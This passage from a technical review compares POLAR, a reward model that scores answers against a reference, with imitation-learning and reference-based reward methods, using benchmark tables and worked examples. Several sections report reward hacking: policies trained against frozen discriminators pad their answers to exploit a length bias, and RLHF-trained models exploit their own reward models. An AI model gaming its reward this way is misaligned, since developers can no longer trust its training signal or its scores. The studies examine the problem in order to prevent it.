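A fairer comparison is with a network trained to use references but without POLAR's pre-training. Dou and colleagues built one at each size, along with an absolute preference model, and trained both on the same 150,000 rankings as POLAR. At 7 billion parameters, the absolute preference model predicted 70.8% of the rankings, the network without POLAR's pre-training predicted 76.5%, and POLAR predicted 76.3%. At 1.8 billion parameters, the figures were 63.3%, 72.6% and 74.0%.

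In this test, the reference thus greatly improved the larger model's score, while pre-training made no measurable difference. On STEM, the reference raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 54.8% to 77.4%, and adding pre-training raised it to 81.0%. In creative writing, the reference raised the score from 65.8% to 86.8%, and the score with pre-training was 85.5%. The abstract presents POLAR's results in these two categories as an advantage over methods without pre-training, but a model given the reference and no pre-training achieves nearly all of that advantage.

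The test has the same format as the fine-tuning, which probably helps explain this. After fine-tuning on 150,000 examples of the same task, a capable language model may have little left to gain from pre-training.

### Training four policies

Pre-training made a clearer difference when the reward models were used to train policies, which is their purpose. Dou and colleagues trained four policies with each reward model and tested them on 20 benchmarks, grouped into general tasks, instruction following, coding, general reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They averaged the results over several random seeds. The absolute preference models could again use references, but consistently did better without them.

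| Policy | Before training | Skywork-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 56.49 | 58.34 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.36 | 49.44 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.95 | 57.84 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.49 | 66.64 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

WorldPM-72B was the best rival for every policy, and POLAR-7B, with a tenth of its parameters, beat it by 2.1 to 6.7 points. POLAR-7B also raised the average score in all six groups for all four policies. Several rivals improved a policy's chat but worsened other skills. InternLM2-20B, for example, raised Llama's score on general tasks from 15.59 to 26.52 but lowered its coding score from 70.69 to 58.57.

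A fall like that is consistent with reward hacking, but a policy can also lose skills because its training neglects them. InternLM credits POLAR with "significantly reducing reward hacking", but the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this. A direct test would track the reward and an independent measure of quality throughout training to see when they diverge.

The overall average depends heavily on three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, in which another language model judges the answers. They account for between 47% and 62% of POLAR-7B's total gain, depending on the policy. Llama's AlpacaEval score, for example, rose from 23.73 to 72.30. Two other chat benchmarks, AlignBench and MT-Bench, barely affect the average because they use a ten-point scale. Gains on the remaining tests were usually smaller, and Llama lost 10 points on MuSR, a test of reasoning over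 long stories.

### Separating the reference from the pre-training

POLAR differs from its rivals in its labels, its use of references and its pre-training, so comparing them can't establish which of these matters. Dou and colleagues therefore repeated the training of InternLM3-8B-Instruct with the two simpler reward models from the preference test. At 7 billion parameters, the absolute preference model raised the policy's score from 56.49 to 59.73. Adding references raised it to 60.76, and adding pre-training as well raised it to 63.18. With smaller reward models, the scores were 57.60, 59.45 and 62.60, respectively.

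The 7-billion-parameter absolute preference model did better than Skywork-27B, which brought the same policy's score only to 58.34. Part of POLAR's lead over Skywork therefore comes from something other than references or pre-training. The most likely source is the labels, because UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the datasets behind most of the rankings, also supplied most of the prompts for training the policies. Dou and colleagues' reward models were therefore trained on prompts much like those whose answers they later scored.

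Broken down by group, the points that references and pre-training added were:

| Group | Reference, 1.8B | Pre-training, 1.8B | Reference, 7B | Pre-training, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | +2.70 | +7.13 | +0.07 | +6.21 |
| Instruction following | +4.40 | +4.65 | −0.05 | +5.00 |
| Coding | +1.47 | +1.28 | +2.25 | +0.64 |
| General reasoning | +0.34 | +1.56 | +1.37 | +0.36 |
| Mathematics | +0.80 | +1.03 | +0.75 | +1.38 |
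| Knowledge | +2.68 | +1.36 | +2.00 | +0.40 |
| Average of 20 benchmarks | +1.85 | +3.15 | +1.03 | +2.42 |

With the larger network, the reference helped mainly with coding, reasoning and knowledge, where it often contains a fact or result that the grader can check. It added nothing to general tasks or instruction following. About 85% of the contribution from pre-training came from those two groups. This is the best evidence for Dou and colleagues' argument, because rules fail on open-ended requests and a learned measure of closeness should be most useful there.

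However, the evidence comes from a single policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which is a favourable test for POLAR because its pre-training included so much text by related models. Dou and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied between seeds, so a difference of about one point is hard to interpret.

The simpler networks also weren't trained on the trillions of tokens that POLAR was, so some of POLAR's advantage could come from the extra training data rather than from learning to tell policies apart. A comparison with a third network trained on the same texts using ordinary next-token prediction would have distinguished between the two explanations.

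### Accuracy on fixed answers and usefulness in training

The two tests gave different results for pre-training. At 7 billion parameters, pre-training lowered accuracy on human rankings by 0.2 points but raised the trained policy's score by 2.42. Dou and colleagues conclude that a good result in a preference test does not guarantee a useful reward.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar mismatch in creative writing. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and choose the better one. Some give only a verdict, while others write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a fixed set of labels at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating. The average gap was 126 Elo points,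 which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

Extra training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. In a separate experiment, Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one reasoning judge as it trained. The copy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later copy with 82.3% accuracy.

These ratings came from another language model, trained on votes on Reddit stories. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. Stories could also be rated highly and still be formulaic. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the gap.

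None of these judges used a reference, so the experiments are evidence about preference tests in general rather than about POLAR. They make it more plausible that pre-training could help in practice without improving accuracy on a fixed set of answers. But they also weaken Dou and colleagues' argument from POLAR's large leads in STEM and creative writing, because those leads come from a preference test.

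Going by the argument about policy stages, the two tests might give different results partly because a preference test uses a fixed collection of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new kinds. Pre-training exposed POLAR to texts from 184 policies, good and bad, which may have prepared it for this change. Dou and colleagues could have tested this by measuring accuracy separately on answers from early and late in a training run, but they don't report doing so.

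### Grading compared with copying

The references alone contain a lot of information. To test whether a policy could benefit as much from copying them, Dou and colleagues used SFT to train three policies on the same prompts and references.

| Policy | Before training | SFT | RFT with POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
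| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

SFT barely changed the overall scores of the two smaller policies, but their scores on individual benchmarks changed a lot. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 37.02 to 56.40 on AlpacaEval and fell from 24.30 to 2.77 on WildBench, although both test open-ended chat. The average mathematics scores of all three policies fell. SFT beat RFT on reading comprehension (DROP) and common-sense completion (HellaSwag) for every policy.

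This may be because the developers of these policies had already fine-tuned them. Copying the wording of four different models can make a policy worse at what it already does well, while RFT lets it improve with less change to its style.

The comparison rules out the references alone as an explanation for POLAR's results. It is weaker evidence on whether POLAR is a better grader than its rivals, because reinforcement learning with an absolute preference model often beats SFT too. InternLM3-8B-Instruct scored 57.92 after training with Skywork-Reward-8B, which used no references, against 56.44 after SFT. Dou and colleagues also don't give the settings for the SFT runs, and a lower learning rate or fewer examples might have hurt performance less.

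### Does more pre-training keep helping?

Dou and colleagues base their claim that POLAR scales like a language model on the same five small networks they used to fit the curve for parameters. They trained these networks on up to 54 billion tokens and also fitted a curve for computation, $L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$, where $L$ is the loss on held-out data and $C$ is the computation used. The two curves have $R^2$ values of 0.989 and 0.991, so each accounts for about 99% of the variation in the measured losses.

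The improvement is predictable but slow. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the predicted loss by 2.9%, and doubling the computation lowers it by 2.3%. The largest network used to fit these curves has only a seventh as many parameters as POLAR-7B. Both curves fall towards zero, but some of the error is unavoidable, so neither can continue indefinitely.

A lower loss means that the network recognises authors better, which is useful only if it leads to better policies. POLAR-7B did train better policies than POLAR-1.8B, with gains of 3.6 points for Llama, 1.9 for another policy and 0.6 for each of the other two. But it had nearly four times the parameters and nearly four times the pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

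With InternLM3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the advantage of pre-training over fine-tuning alone shrank from 3.15 points with a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model to 2.42 with a 7-billion-parameter one. If pre-training were the part that scales best, that advantage should have held steady or grown. Two model sizes and one policy are too few to establish a trend.

### How many labels POLAR saves

Dou and colleagues give two conflicting label counts for Skywork-Reward-8B, and the larger is almost certainly a mistake. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives 80,000 pairs for version 0.2 of the Llama-based Skywork model, which matches the smaller count.

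POLAR did use far fewer labels than some other reward models. WorldPM-72B used about 100 times as many labelled examples, and InternLM2-7B-Reward learned from more than 2.4 million pairs, some of them labelled by AI systems. But the number of labels is a poor guide to a reward model's quality. In the preference test, Skywork-27B, trained on 80,000 curated pairs, beat InternLM2-20B, trained on 2.4 million. This suggests that developers can also reduce their need for labels by choosing them more carefully.

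Unlike absolute preference models, POLAR also needs a reference answer for every reinforcement learning prompt. In fields where strong language models are unreliable, developers would need to pay experts to write these answers. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. In preliminary trials, they found that a reference from a different prompt with a similar line of reasoning could also work, which would let developers reuse references, but they have not yet tested this systematically.

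### Results on later models

InternLM later published results for Qwen3-8B, a newer policy. The pre-training pool had included several earlier Qwen models but not this one. The policy trained on a public dataset, AM-DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distilled, and reasoned at length before answering. Its scores rose on all 18 benchmarks. The largest gains were again in open-ended chat (WildBench, from 58.43 to 72.09) and basic programming (MBPP, from 83.66 to 93.00). On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics benchmark, the score rose only from 75.52 to 75.83.

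This run is some evidence that POLAR can grade an unseen policy and help a model that is already strong. InternLM did not train Qwen3-8B with another reward model or with SFT on the same data, so the results don't show how much of the improvement is due to POLAR.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also used POLAR in a much larger project, the scientific model Intern-S1. According to the *Intern-S1 Technical Report* (2025), POLAR provided the reward for tasks that are hard to verify, such as creative writing and chat. The laboratory evidently found POLAR practical enough for one of its main models. But the same laboratory ran this project, the Qwen3-8B experiment and the original tests, so none of them is an independent replication.

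## The case that this is imitation learning

POLAR rewards a policy for writing answers like those of a stronger model. Researchers in robotics and control have long called this kind of training imitation learning. The learner sees examples of an expert's behaviour and tries to match it, with no other reward. On this view, POLAR is a new, large-scale version of an established method, and what researchers know about that method should apply to it.

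### From copying an expert to passing for one

The simplest imitation method, behavioural cloning, trains the learner to repeat the expert's action in each recorded situation. SFT is behavioural cloning applied to text. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main weakness of behavioural cloning in robot control. The learner trains only on situations the expert met, so an early mistake can take it into an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

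Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is the best available, and then trains a policy on that reward. The reward covers whole trajectories, which avoids the problem of compounding errors. But many versions have to run reinforcement learning again each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a cheaper method, GAIL, which repeats three steps:

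1. The learner acts, producing a batch of trajectories.
2. A second network, the discriminator, trains to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Its output $D$ is the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert.
3. The learner gets a reward that rises with $D$, such as $-\log(1-D)$, and takes one reinforcement learning step.

Suppose the expert answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and the learner does so 50% of the time. The best possible discriminator gives "yes" a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.5) = 0.62$ of coming from the expert, and "no" a probability of 0.29. The rewards are then 0.96 and 0.34, so the learner says "yes" more often. If it overshoots to 95%, the retrained discriminator gives rewards of 0.61 for "yes" and 1.61 for "no", which push it back toward 80%. At exactly 80%, both answers get a reward of 0.69, so the rewards no longer push the learner toward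 either one.

Ho and Ermon prove a general version of this result. With perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour and no limits on the form of the reward, the learner ends up taking each action in each situation exactly as often as the expert. Real demonstrations are finite, and matching them exactly would stop the learner from doing anything the expert happened not to do in the sample. GAIL therefore pursues a softer goal, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes as

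$$\min_\pi \; D_{\text{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ measure how often the learner and the expert take each action in each situation. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and $H$ rewards the learner for keeping some randomness.

GAIL produces a policy but does not identify what the expert was trying to achieve, which is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify it as inverse reinforcement learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also notes that the learned rewards may not correspond to any true reward. In the example, the final discriminator rewards "yes" and "no" equally, although the expert says "yes" four times as often.

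### How POLAR differs from GAIL

Dou and colleagues name GAIL and a later method, *DIRECT* (2023), as the main precedents for POLAR. DIRECT replaces the expert with a store of the learner's own most successful trajectories, and its discriminator compares new behaviour with them. Dou and colleagues describe both methods as designed mainly for single tasks, and say that POLAR learns from many policies "instead of relying on expert demonstrations". This is true of pre-training, but the reinforcement learning that follows used 1.25 million demonstrations, one for every prompt.

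GAIL's discriminator encodes one expert's behavior in its weights, so a new expert requires a new discriminator. POLAR takes the demonstration as an input, so the same network can compare a candidate with an answer from any source. GAIL's discriminator also learns to tell the expert from the current learner, while POLAR learned to tell 184 policies apart before the learner began training, and its weights then stayed fixed.

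Freezing the scorer changes the policy that training produces. In the earlier two-policy example, the ideal POLAR score favours "yes" by the same margin however often the learner already says it. GAIL would correct a learner that says "yes" more often than the target policy does, but with POLAR only the KL penalty restrains it.

### Learning to pass for GPT-5

Developers often train a small language model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher is a commercial product, they usually see only its text, not its probabilities, so the standard approach is SFT on its answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced most of that SFT with GAIL-like adversarial training, which they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

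The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 chat prompts. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with a reward head added, and a Bradley-Terry loss trained it to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Its input was only the prompt and the answer being scored, whereas POLAR also takes a reference. After one epoch of preparation, which included SFT for the student, the student and discriminator trained in turn for two more epochs.

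GPT-4o then graded each student's answers alongside its own. The table shows the scores and average answer lengths, in tokens, on held-out prompts from the same chat dataset. The teacher scored 51.7 with an average length of 329.

| Student | Score before | Score, SFT | Score, GAD | Length before | Length, SFT | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
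| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat SFT for every student, and also on three other sets of prompts, where SFT improved the Qwen students little or not at all. In the 14-billion-parameter case that Chi and colleagues examined, the student trained by SFT shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the one trained by GAD, but scored lower. The researchers conclude that SFT memorises local phrasing while GAD picks up the teacher's broader style.

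Before training, every student wrote answers about as long as the teacher's. After GAD the answers were 13% to 33% longer, which would not have happened if the students had truly come to match the teacher. Chi and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length, so if GPT-4o scores long answers higher, that could account for part of the gain. Human evaluators also preferred GAD, though, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing.

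Chi and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator. They trained it for two epochs on answers from a student that had been through SFT, then used it as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The discriminator that kept training was not exploited this way over thousands of steps.

### Keeping old mistakes in view

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can stop penalising earlier faults. For example, if a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing questions, the discriminator soon trains only on refusals and may no longer penalise invented facts when they reappear. To prevent this, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while the student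 still learned only from its fresh answers.

They prove that the best possible score for such a discriminator is

$$r^*(x,\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\tau \mid x)}{q(\tau \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the student answers that it trains against. The ideal POLAR score is a log ratio of the same form. Changing the negative examples therefore changes the reward itself, even if the teacher stays the same.

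In their worked example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the current student does the reverse. The ideal reward is 2.77 higher for A than for B. If recent versions of the student gave the two answers equally often, mixing in those answers reduces the gap to 2.01. A still gets the higher reward, but the reward depends less on any one version of the student.

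Ma and colleagues trained two students with the same GPT-5-Chat data and tested them with three judges on four chat benchmarks. Adding the older comparisons to the fresh ones raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. It also made the discriminator steadier, as its accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once instead of six times.

POLAR goes much further, since all of its pre-training negatives predate the learner. That variety may protect it from forgetting, but it can't learn new faults the learner develops during training. Ma and colleagues kept half of each batch fresh, so their results support training a discriminator on old samples as well as new ones, but not freezing it.

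### A discriminator that a developer can read

It is hard to tell what a large discriminator network has learned to reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) introduce PARED, a method whose discriminator takes as input only a few properties of an answer, chosen by the developer. Their experiments used eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. A logistic model uses these features, their squares and their pairwise products to estimate the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.

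Despite the paper's title, language models wrote the demonstrations. GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once under instructions for adult users and once under stricter instructions for children. Wiliński and colleagues trained a separate discriminator for each audience, then used both to train a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers excluded pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

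SFT on the demonstrations won 79.0% of the comparisons. PARED alone won 72.1%, but PARED applied after SFT won 85.8%. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after SFT won 73.8%, less than SFT alone, so learning the feature weights from the demonstrations helped in this setting. With another policy, Gemma 3-4B, the simple average did better than PARED after SFT, winning 75.9% compared with 61.8%.

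Wiliński and colleagues used the features to examine a case of reward hacking. They fitted a discriminator to the demonstrations and the initial policy's answers, and froze it. Its coefficients on length were positive for both audiences, so a policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers. When they trained the SFT policy against this discriminator, its average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a held-out demonstration above one of the policy's answers only about 8% of the time.

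When they instead refitted the discriminator to recent answers throughout training, average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the discriminator ranked the demonstration higher about 54% of the time, close to chance. They repeated both runs without length as a feature. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the original model.

| Features | Starting policy | Frozen | Refitted |
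|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| With length | After SFT | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Without length | Original | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Without length | After SFT | 83.7 | 84.6 |

Training against the frozen reward made the SFT policy much worse when length was one of the discriminator's features, but freezing made almost no difference once length was removed. Refitting therefore matters most when the discriminator relies on a feature that the policy can easily exaggerate, and a developer who notices such a feature can remove it instead.

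POLAR is frozen too, but the comparison with these failures is imperfect. The frozen discriminators in PARED and GAD learned how one expert differed from one early policy, and had no reference answer for judging when an answer had become too long. POLAR can compare a candidate's length with the reference's, and it trained on a much wider range of bad answers. Its policies also went through about 1,200 rounds of training and ended with higher average benchmark scores, so they didn't collapse as Chi and colleagues' student did. But POLAR has billions of weights and no equivalent of PARED's length coefficient, so a developer would have to discover a shortcut from the policy's behaviour.

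### Why grading can beat copying

It is odd that these methods beat SFT, because a reward model learned from demonstrations or preferences can't add information about them, and neither can the learner's own answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to ICLR 2026, proves that if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then learning a reward and optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the data.

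In practice the two differ. The submission's main experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise texts, using human preferences between summaries. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, won 49.7% of comparisons with human-written summaries. The online version trained a reward model on the same pairs, used it to rank new summaries from the policy, and applied the DPO loss to the best and worst. It won 56.1% with the same starting point and number of updates. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 52.2%.

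The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A neural network needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule than a complicated one, so the preference data may be enough to train a good reward model but not to train a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, which rules out many bad policies. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the policy.

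If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this in two ways. With summaries limited to two words, where there is little to plan, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second test scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference that wasn't given to the reward model. To judge well, the reward model would have had to predict the reference for each text, which would have been enough to write the summary too. Online training scored 0.352, against 0.354 for ordinary DPO.

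POLAR is given the reference, so it needs to learn only how to compare two answers, a skill that carries over from one prompt to the next. This should make judging an answer much easier than writing one, and would help explain why reinforcement learning with POLAR improved policies that SFT on the same references barely changed. However, the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because POLAR also uses information from pre-training and human rankings that SFT didn't use.

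A student's limited size may be another reason. SFT heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so a student too small to reproduce all of the teacher's behaviour spreads its probability thinly across it. Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a toy teacher whose answers fell into several distinct clusters and a student that could represent only one. SFT spread the student's probability over all the clusters and the answers between them, while GAD concentrated it on one cluster.

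### The demonstrator sets the goal

If closeness to demonstrations is the whole reward, under ideal conditions the learner gives every answer, including mistakes, as often as the demonstrator does. A developer who chooses the demonstrator therefore chooses the goal of training, even without writing down any preferences. In PARED, for example, the same model provided the demonstrations for the adult and child versions, and changing its instructions was enough to produce a different reward.

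A reward learned from a target model's answers reproduces the model's faults as well as its strengths. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish a language model's answers after RLHF from its answers before. The network estimates the same log ratio that Dou and colleagues derived for POLAR. New policies trained on this recovered reward were nearly indistinguishable from the RLHF-trained target, winning 48–52% of comparisons with it. The targets had learned to exploit their own reward models, for example by writing too much. Beigi and colleagues could find those habits in the recovered reward, and had to identify and remove the faulty parts.

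In practice, training falls well short of producing a perfect copy of the demonstrator. After PARED training from the original Qwen model, a discriminator still ranked a demonstration above the policy's answer 68% of the time, down from 83%. PARED also compares only the chosen features, so a policy could match all of them and differ from the demonstrator in every other way.

A stronger defense of POLAR is that fine-tuning on human rankings makes it more than imitation, because a wrong fact can then lower a candidate's score more than an unusual phrase does. The annotators' rankings determine which kinds of resemblance count in POLAR, as the choice of features does in PARED.

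This does depart from GAIL, but the reference is still the target. The top-ranked answer always served as the reference, so POLAR's fine-tuning data never included a candidate that people had judged better than the reference. POLAR's references also stay fixed throughout training, whereas DIRECT can move beyond its early examples because it uses a separate measure of success to replace them with better ones.

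The reply also weakens Dou and colleagues' claim to avoid manually defined preferences. If fine-tuning makes POLAR more than imitation, the standard that makes the difference comes from the annotators' rankings. Training a policy with the base checkpoint, which was not trained on rankings, would help show how much of POLAR's success depends on them.

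## Other ways to use a reference in a reward

POLAR gives an answer a high score for being close to the reference. A teacher with a model answer usually checks an essay's facts and coverage against it, but can still give a higher mark to an essay that improves on it. Several research groups have built rewards that use a reference as the teacher does, and others have measured resemblance by much simpler means than POLAR does. A useful way to compare these methods is to ask whether an answer better than the reference would score higher than a word-for-word copy of it.

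### Counting shared words

BLEU, an old measure of translation quality, counts the word sequences that a candidate shares with a reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $w_n$ is the weight for length $n$. BP lowers the score when the candidate's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$.

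Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the reference is "Boil the egg for six minutes, then cool it in cold water." One candidate changes "six" to "sixteen", which would give a hard yolk. Another improves on the reference: "Boil it for six minutes, then cool it in cold water. Large eggs need seven." For simplicity, this example computes BLEU from single words and pairs only, with equal weights. A copy of the reference scores 1. The sixteen-minute answer shares 11 of its 12 words and 9 of its 11 pairs, so it scores $\sqrt{0.917 \times 0.818} = 0.87$. The improved answer is the best of the three but scores lowest, at 0.62, because it shares only 10 of its 15 words and 8 of its 14 pairs.

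Despite such cases, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU often agrees with people. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, and had several language models write references. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the users' favourite 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer gave 65.1%, and two absolute preference models from the Skywork family reached 76.7% and 77.6%. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer shared the language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference, so it got a higher BLEU score.

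Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, worse than judging by length alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, gave only 69.5%, probably because its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being graded.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained on the 5,000 prompts, out of 50,000, for which the initial policy's answers overlapped least with the references. The table gives the averages over four chat benchmarks.

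| Policy | Before training | SFT | BLEU | Absolute preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's average by only one point and lowered the smaller one's by 4.3, so the gains came from BLEU. However, the Qwen models had no instruction tuning and the Llama model had only a short round of it. A policy at this early stage still has to learn to answer in the right format and at a sensible length, and word overlap can detect both.

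BLEU matched human judgments least often on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct solutions can look very different. This fits an earlier finding by Su and colleagues that a word-overlap reward lowered a policy's mathematics score.

### A small network that rates similarity

A learned measure can recognise a paraphrase that BLEU would miss. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built one called PrefBERT, with 150 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the smaller POLAR. It reads the reference and the candidate together, without the prompt, and condenses them into a vector $h$. The score is

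$$r(\tau^*, \tau) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 answers that already had quality ratings from 1 to 5 against a reference. They rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and minimised the squared error.

The PrefBERT paper compared PrefBERT with two other similarity measures, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and with GRM, an absolute preference model with 20 times as many parameters. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and BERTScore compares the words' embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses to represent them. GPT-4 rated the trained policies' answers from 1 to 5.

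| Policy | Before training | SFT | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | PrefBERT | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.59 | 2.59 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.21 | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.47 | 3.74 | 3.79 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore made both policies worse, whereas BLEU had improved all three of Chang and colleagues' policies. The likely reason is the quality of the references, which came from Reddit users, web documents and an older OpenAI model. Both policies had already been instruction-tuned, so they probably wrote answers that GPT-4 would rate above many of the references, and rewarding resemblance made their answers worse. SFT on the same references also lowered both policies' ratings.

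PrefBERT raised the ratings with the same references, so it must reward something besides resemblance to the reference. It may have learned what good answers look like in general, as an absolute preference model does. Training a policy with mismatched references would show how much PrefBERT's scores depend on the reference.

The rating scale still leaves little room for a better answer to score above the reference, because a faithful copy of the reference should already score close to 1. Nothing in the squared-error loss rewards a larger gap between the two.

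### How likely the policy is to write the reference

The probability that a policy gives to the reference can itself be the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use it in a method called VeriFree. The policy $\pi_\phi$ writes its reasoning $z$ but stops before its final answer. The training program inserts the reference answer $\tau^*$ at that point and computes

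$$r(x, \tau^*, z) = \pi_\phi(\tau^* \mid x, z).$$

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from an exact-match check. Suppose that after some line of reasoning the policy would write the right answer 70% of the time. An exact-match check gives that reasoning a 1 or a 0, depending on which answer the policy samples, and the average over many samples is 0.7. VeriFree gives it 0.7 directly. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates point in the same direction on average as those from the exact-match check and are never noisier.

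Each VeriFree update makes good reasoning more likely and also makes the reference more likely to follow it. VeriFree weights the second effect by the probability the policy assigns to the reference after that reasoning. Some earlier methods used a fixed weight of 1, which can teach a policy to ignore its own reasoning. For example, if the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples and the reference is "6", those methods still train the policy to write "6" next.

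On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 33.3% to 46.9% without a second model. Training with a separate language model to check the answers raised it to 47.0%.

A reward equal to the probability of the reference answer is too low when a correct answer has several forms. If the reference is "8/5" and sound reasoning leads the policy to write "1.6" with probability 0.6 and "8/5" with probability 0.3, the reward is 0.3, although 90% of its answers would be right. Long references also make the reward tiny, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.8 per token, a 200-token reference has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, point out that VeriFree and a similar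 method, RLPR, had been tested only on references of about ten words.

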